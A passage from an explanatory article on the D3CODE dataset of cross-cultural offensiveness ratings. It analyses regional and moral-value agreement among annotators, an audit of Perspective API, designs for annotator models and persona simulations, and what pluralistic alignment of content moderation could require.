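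No cluster matches a region, which supports the point that people in the same region hold different values. Differences in answering habits could also produce the contrast between clusters 0 and 3. *D3CODE* states that some clusters have no intuitive interpretation and need qualitative study.

### Do people with similar values agree more?

The Group Association Index (GAI) compares agreement inside a group with the group's agreement with everyone else:

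GAI = IRR / XRR

Inter-rater reliability (IRR) measures agreement among the group's members, and cross-replication reliability (XRR) measures agreement between members and outsiders. Both correct for chance, so 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. A GAI above 1 means members agree with one another more than with outsiders.

For Sub-Saharan Africa, the IRR is 0.14 and the XRR is 0.10. Dividing them gives 1.40, while the published GAI is 1.36, because the team divided the figures before rounding. *D3CODE* reports these scores for all 14 groups:

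| Group | IRR | XRR | GAI | GAI significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arab Culture | 0.13 | 0.11 | 1.17 | before correction only |
| Indian Cultural Sphere | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.04 | no |
| Latin America | 0.13 | 0.11 | 1.15 | before correction only |
| North America | 0.14 | 0.11 | 1.31 | yes |
| Oceania | 0.12 | 0.10 | 1.15 | before correction only |
| Sinosphere | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1.00 | no |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.14 | 0.10 | 1.36 | yes |
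| Western Europe | 0.14 | 0.11 | 1.22 | yes |
| Moral cluster 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 1.05 | no |
| Moral cluster 1 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 1.04 | no |
| Moral cluster 2 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 1.46 | yes |
| Moral cluster 3 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.75 | yes |
| Moral cluster 4 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 1.00 | no |
| Moral cluster 5 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.97 | no |

Six of the eight regions have a GAI significantly above 1, and three of them remain significant after correcting for the number of tests. Only one of the six moral clusters has a GAI significantly above 1. Cluster 2 has the highest score of any group, but cluster 3 is significantly below 1, so its members agree with outsiders more than with each other. They reject most of the questionnaire's statements but seem to have little else in common. The GAI averages about 1.18 for regions and 1.05 for clusters.

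Groups of annotators sorted by moral values mostly don't agree more than groups sorted by region, which counts against the claim that values matter far more than region. *D3CODE* acknowledges that the regions are generally more distinct than the value groups, but the FAccT paper doesn't include this comparison.

The two results can be partly reconciled. The clusters use all six foundations, but only care and purity mediated the regional differences, so loyalty or authority may have put people who react to comments in the same way into different clusters. Clustering also loses information by treating everyone in a group as alike. Groups based on care alone might do better. The regression and the GAI also measure different things, since a value can slightly raise all of someone's ratings without changing which comments that person finds worst.

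Agreement is low in every group, from 0.07 to 0.18. Even in cluster 2, knowing how one member rated a comment helps little in predicting another member's rating. Agreement is low partly because the comments were deliberately chosen to be divisive. When agreement is this low, a small difference can produce a high GAI. Sub-Saharan Africa's GAI of 1.36 reflects a difference of only about 0.04 between two low levels of agreement, so it doesn't indicate a strong regional view.

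### Are moral foundations the right measure?

The MFQ-2 has advantages for a cross-cultural study. Atari and colleagues developed it with people from 25 populations and tested it on 3,902 people in 19 countries, seven of which are also in D3CODE. Its six scores were internally consistent in all 19, with reliability between 0.73 and 0.95. The original questionnaire did much worse, and *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a 2026 review, found limited evidence that its structure holds outside the West.

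To compare averages between countries, researchers need people with the same underlying values to give similar answers wherever they live. Purity again did poorly when Atari and colleagues tested this. They accepted up to 25% of deviating values in one part of the test, and purity had 39.5%. They advise caution in comparing groups on purity, the foundation that differs most between D3CODE's regions. They also tested the questionnaire in local languages, while D3CODE's annotators worked in English, so the good results may not fully carry over.

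A later study of AI-generated images also links care and purity to disagreement. In *Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025), 637 annotators judged how harmful 1,000 images were and wrote 5,372 comments on them. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o then labeled the moral concerns in each comment. Care and purity language were each associated with slightly lower agreement among annotators (a coefficient of 0.04), while the other four moral foundations showed no significant link. Comments that expressed care, equality or purity were also associated with higher harm ratings.

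This is weaker support for D3CODE than it first appears. Wang and colleagues measured the language of the comments, not the annotators' values. A remark about nudity counts as purity language, but it may reflect the image more than the annotator. A third of the annotators wrote no comments. Three of D3CODE's four authors also worked on the image study, so that study isn't an independent replication.

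The alternatives D3CODE names are Schwartz's value survey, the World Values Survey, and morality as cooperation, which derives moral rules from the problems people face in living and working together. It also suggests interviews and ethnography, which could reveal why someone took offence. None of the questionnaires is an obvious improvement, since they all cover broad values rather than speech.

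Narrower attitudes, such as the beliefs about free speech and racism that Sap and colleagues studied, might predict the ratings better. Musa and colleagues note that some researchers have explored liberty and honour as further moral foundations, which the MFQ-2 does not measure. Valuing liberty could affect how much rudeness people tolerate, and valuing honour could affect how seriously they take an insult.

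## Using the data to model annotators and to align AI systems

A developer can use D3CODE to audit an existing system by checking whose judgments it matches, or to train a system that predicts how different people would judge a comment. Davani and colleagues carried out a small audit and proposed training such a system, but did not train one in either of their papers. Later studies of other datasets suggest that such predictions work best when the model has a person's past ratings, and that a description of the person's background is usually a poor substitute for those ratings.

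### Whose judgments did Perspective match?

For the audit, Davani and colleagues compared D3CODE's ratings with two sets of toxicity scores for the same comments, one from Jigsaw's original annotators and one from Perspective API, a Google tool that scores text from 0 to 1. They calculated how strongly each region's majority labels for the comments correlated with the scores.

Perspective's scores best matched the majority judgments in Latin America and Arab Culture. Jigsaw's labels best matched those in Sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America and Western Europe, though even these correlations were weak. Both matched the judgments in the Sinosphere and Oceania least.

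The researchers offer two explanations. The first is that annotators in the Sinosphere and Oceania gave low ratings, whereas Jigsaw's labels and Perspective's scores were fairly high, averaging 0.43 and 0.39. This can affect the correlations only indirectly, because lowering every score in one set by the same amount doesn't change a correlation. But a correlation tends to shrink when a region's majority rarely labels items offensive, because the majority labels then vary less. The second explanation is that companies recruit many annotators in the Global South, which fits Latin America and Sub-Saharan Africa but not Western Europe.

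Noise may also contribute, since one changed rating can flip a regional majority. Annotators agreed with one another least in the Sinosphere, so its majority labels are probably the noisiest. Agreement in Oceania was about average, so noise explains less there. A fairer audit would also measure how well annotators from other regions match each region's labels, and use that as the baseline for Perspective.

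Perspective's scores agreed slightly more with the ratings of annotators who care more about preventing harm. Agreement was 0.027 higher for each extra point on care (p < .001), while purity had no significant effect. Annotators who score high on care also rate comments as more offensive, so this result may only mean that Perspective's scores are fairly high too.

These results describe the version of Perspective that the team tested for the 2024 paper. The method would also work for newer systems. A developer could have a language model rate the 4,554 comments and compare its ratings with each group's. However, the comments and Jigsaw's labels have been public for years, so a language model may have seen them in training.

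### Kinds of annotator model

An annotator model predicts how a particular person or group would label an item. Xu and Jurgens describe two main designs for predicting individual ratings. In both, a language model first represents comment *i* as a list of numbers, *h_i*.

In the simpler design, all annotators share the part of the model that processes the text, and each has a separate output at the last step. D3CODE would require 4,309 outputs, each trained on at most 35 ratings.

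The other design also represents each annotator *j* by a list of numbers, *e_j*, which the model learns from that person's ratings:

P(rating of comment *i* by annotator *j*) = softmax(φ(*h_i*, *e_j*))

Here φ is a learned function that combines the comment with the person, and softmax turns the result into probabilities that add up to 1. People who rate alike tend to get similar lists, so the model can use one person's ratings to improve its predictions for another. This works better than separate outputs when thousands of people have each rated only a few items, so it suits D3CODE better.

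A developer can also give a language model a description of a person, such as "a 35-year-old woman from Egypt", and have it predict her rating. The developer can use the model as it is or train it further on real ratings. But two people with the same description get the same prediction, even if they rate differently.

Other models predict the share of people who would choose each rating. Developers can use these predictions to find contentious comments, but not to learn which people disagree.

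### An invented comment with 24 raters

Suppose three people in each of eight regions rate a comment, and the numbers who call it offensive are 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0. Only 10 of the 24 raters call it offensive, so the majority label is "not offensive", even though most raters in three of the regions disagree.

| Training method | What the model learns from this comment |
|---|---|
| Majority label | "Not offensive" for everyone |
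| Separate outputs | One example for each of 24 outputs, and nothing for the other 4,285 |
| Learned representations | The 24 people's answers, which also affect predictions for people who rate like them |
| Descriptions that give only the region | "Offensive" in three regions, "not offensive" in five |
| Shares | About 42% say "offensive" |

The majority label matches the answers of 14 of the 24 people, while each region's own majority label matches 19. Most of this improvement would be expected even if region made no difference, because at least two of the three people in a region must always agree with their majority. If the ten "offensive" answers had been distributed randomly among the 24 people, the regional majorities would still match about 18 people's answers on average.

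A model is therefore best tested by having it predict the answers of people it has not seen. Three people are also too few to estimate a region's opinion of one comment. If two of three call it offensive, the true share in the region could be anywhere from about 9% to 99%.

### What a pluralistic system could do with the predictions

Pluralistic alignment means designing AI systems to represent or serve people with different values, instead of one averaged view. Its requirements depend on what the system does.

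If someone asked a chatbot about the invented comment, it could answer that people disagree and explain both views. This requires only evidence that both views are common, and a split of 10 against 14 is good enough. The chatbot would have to get the reasons for each view from elsewhere, because D3CODE's annotators didn't give any.

A filter that hides comments from one user could adapt to that user. It would need to predict the user's own judgment, because the majority view in their region would often differ from it. In the three regions where one person in three called the comment offensive, a filter that followed the regional majority would still show it to those people.

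A system could also reproduce the spread of opinion by answering "offensive" about 42% of the time. This would suit a simulated survey but not website moderation, where identical comments would be kept or removed at random.

A website that must keep or remove a comment for everyone still needs a single decision. Xu and Jurgens describe a system called Jury Learning that predicts individual votes and lets the developer choose the make-up of the jury. That choice can decide the outcome. The 42% gives every region equal weight. If half of a website's users lived in the region where all three people objected, and the rest were spread evenly over the other seven, weighting by users would raise the estimate to two thirds. The developer has to decide whether to weight people by region, by number of users or by how directly a comment affects them.

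### Do descriptions of people help?

Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) show in *Learning Moral Diversity* how well personal outputs can work with plenty of data. They used the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, in which 23 annotators labelled more than 5,000 tweets each on average. They measured success by macro F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and weights every label equally. A model that ignored who the annotator was scored 62.6 out of 100. Adding each person's general leaning towards particular labels raised the score to 66.8, and a full personal output raised it to 72.8.

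The full output has 771 parameters per annotator for each moral foundation, far more than 35 ratings can determine. The simpler version, with three parameters per annotator, is a more realistic model for D3CODE. Ren and colleagues also tested only on new tweets from the same 23 people, so the gains don't show that the model would work for other annotators.

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested both situations. They trained Llama 3 8B, a fairly small open language model, on about 148,000 ratings by 2,614 people in the United States. The ratings covered intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, sentiment and the safety of chatbot conversations. Some versions of the model received only the text, while others also received the annotator's demographic details (age, gender, race and education), an ID number, or both.

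On new texts rated by annotators from the training data, the descriptions helped a little and the ID numbers helped much more. Adding descriptions to the ID numbers made no substantial difference. With new annotators, neither helped noticeably. The small gain from descriptions came mostly from people whose combination of traits was unique in the test data, so the model was apparently using the descriptions to identify individual annotators.

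The same problem could arise with D3CODE, because its background data and moral scores must together single out many annotators. A model that predicted ratings better with this information might have learned how valuing care affects ratings, or it might only have learned to identify individual annotators. Testing it on annotators absent from its training data would show which had happened.

*PERSEVAL* (Lo, Casola and colleagues, 2025) always tests models on people who did not supply the main training data. On a dataset of chatbot conversations, adding demographic information raised macro F1 for these people from 34.0 to 40.0. This seems to contradict Orlikowski and colleagues, who used a version of the same dataset but allowed the same conversations to appear in training and testing. When Lo and colleagues allowed this too, the gain shrank to 1.3 points. On three datasets about irony, abuse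 and hate speech, adding demographics to the same kind of model raised its score on new texts by at most 0.3 points and lowered it by up to 1.3.

Lo and colleagues also gave language models either a description of the person or five of that person's own ratings, chosen for their relevance to the new text. The table shows F1 scores for the label of interest, such as "hate speech", without any further training of the models:

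| Task and model | Text only | Description | Five own ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, Llama 3.1 | 59.3 | 51.5 | 62.6 |
| Hate speech, Mixtral | 64.8 | 64.4 | 63.2 |
| Irony, Llama 3.1 | 52.9 | 48.4 | 54.6 |
| Irony, Mixtral | 48.7 | 50.7 | 55.3 |
| Abuse about Brexit, Llama 3.1 | 50.2 | 52.7 | 33.0 |
| Abuse about Brexit, Mixtral | 25.5 | 34.4 | 44.8 |

A person's own ratings did better than a description in four of the six cases but failed badly in one. The Brexit dataset has only six annotators, so its results may reflect the peculiarities of a few people.

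### Do simulated groups disagree like real ones?

Even if descriptions of people don't predict individuals' ratings, they might reproduce how much groups disagree. Piot and Parapar (2026), in *From Self to Other*, tested this on hate-speech ratings by telling three open language models to adopt an identity, such as that of a woman or a Christian. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

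| | Real annotators | Llama 3.1 8B | Nemo 12B | Qwen 3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.14 |
| White and Black | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| Christian and atheist | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Liberal and conservative | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

Llama and Qwen greatly exaggerated the differences between groups. Nemo came close to the human figures except on politics, where it also exaggerated the difference. But a matching kappa shows only that simulated men and women disagree about as often as real ones, and the simulated ones may disagree about different comments.

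Other models err in the opposite direction. In *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum*, Sarumi, Welch and colleagues (2025) gave the older Llama 2 13B descriptions of the six Brexit annotators. Agreement among the simulated annotators was between 0.58 and 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.35 among the real ones.

All these models are small by current standards, and stronger ones may do better. The errors are still a reason to check simulated groups against real people before relying on them, and researchers can use D3CODE to do this for 21 countries.

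### Which traits and words matter

The reanalysis by Maurer and colleagues suggests what an annotator model could learn from D3CODE. They looked for effects of annotators' traits, the wording of comments, and combinations of the two. Care was the only trait that had an effect by itself in both random halves of the annotators, and no feature of the wording did. About 40% of the effects they found were combinations, in which a type of word or text affected some people's ratings more than others'. For example, women may have given higher ratings to comments with slurs about prostitution.

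This favours models that consider the annotator and the text together over models that only raise or lower all of an annotator's ratings. But many of the effects appeared in only one of the halves, so a flexible model could easily learn patterns that don't hold for new annotators.

The three other datasets of harmful language gave different results. In two of them, no annotator trait had an effect by itself and most of the effects came from wording. In the third, the most consistent predictors were whether annotators were happy to see a comment and whether they thought a website should remove it. It is not surprising that these answers predict the rating, since the questions are so similar to it. The questions also have to be asked again for every comment, so they are of little use for predicting reactions to new ones.

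### What a rating of 3 means

An annotator model also has to account for differences in how people use the rating scale. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) studies these differences in safety ratings of AI-generated images and toxicity ratings of online comments. It cites D3CODE but does not analyse it.

Their method tests whether each step up in a group's ratings, from 0 to 4, corresponds to a higher chance that the item is harmful according to a reference judgment. It also tests whether the ratings separate harmful items from harmless ones overall. A group can do well on the second test and poorly on the first, for example if the items it rates 3 are no more likely to be harmful than those it rates 1.

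When the reference for the images came from experts following written guidelines, East Asian and Latino annotators separated harmful from harmless images about as well as other groups, but their higher ratings were a less reliable sign of greater harm. When the reference came from the other annotators, Black annotators matched it least on both measures. The result therefore depends partly on whose judgment is the standard, and a low score doesn't mean that a group rates badly. Mishra and colleagues warn against using the measures to exclude groups.

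D3CODE's binary labels apply the same cut-off to everyone, but a model trained on the full ratings could learn each person's threshold for calling something offensive. Developers who use ratings to train a chatbot also have to account for differences in people's thresholds. Mishra and colleagues suggest that developers inspect the items that one group rates differently from the rest, and keep those that reflect a distinct view of harm.

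### Limits of the data for training

Each annotator gave at most 35 ratings, so a developer who sets aside ten per person for testing has at most 25 left to learn from. This may be enough to estimate whether someone tends to rate high or low, but probably not to learn how they react to religion, sex and politics separately.

Dividing the comments into about 130 fixed sets makes this harder. People who rated different sets have no comments in common, so a model can compare them only by treating different comments as similar or by using the raters' backgrounds.

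D3CODE is better suited to testing than to training. A useful experiment would predict the ratings of annotators held out of training, first from the text alone and then from the text plus their region, their care score, or ten of their own ratings. This would show whether moral values improve predictions for new people, a question that the studies of demographic descriptions do not answer.

The comments are also a limited guide to how people judge chatbots. In online discussions, the usual problem is one person insulting another, but a chatbot can be polite and still give dangerous advice or take sides in a religious dispute. The FAccT paper's abstract presents the findings as relevant to building AI models for a pluralistic world, but the study included no chatbot answers. *D3CODE* also acknowledges that English comments probably contain less about the politics, celebrations and social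 groups of many of the regions it covers.

### Local norms and minorities

The ethics statement of *D3CODE* warns against using the results to set platform policies. The researchers write that if one group calls more comments offensive than another, that doesn't mean moderation should differ for that group. They don't regard any group's labels as more correct. In the FAccT paper, they add that they aren't calling for companies to recruit annotators by their moral values.

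The same paper nevertheless suggests that aligning AI models with the moral foundations people value could be effective and efficient. The evidence for this is thin, because the moral foundation of care seems to explain little of the variation in ratings. A company that tried it would also have to ask users about their moral values or infer them, which raises privacy problems. A simple setting for how much rude language to show would avoid those problems.

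Davani and colleagues also recognise a more serious conflict, which is that following a society's norms can harm minorities within it. If most people in a country see nothing wrong with insults against gay people, a filter trained on that country's majority labels will let the insults through in a place where gay people may have the least protection. Lo and colleagues repeat a similar warning from earlier research that studying how white supremacists rate hate speech may be informative, but training a moderation system on their ratings would hurt the people they target.

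The researchers recommend working with the affected communities and relying on international regulation to protect human rights. In practice, a company could set minimum protections for everyone and follow local preferences in milder cases, such as swearing. D3CODE can't show whether those protections match what minorities want, because the researchers did not ask about sexual orientation or analyse divisions specific to one region, such as caste.
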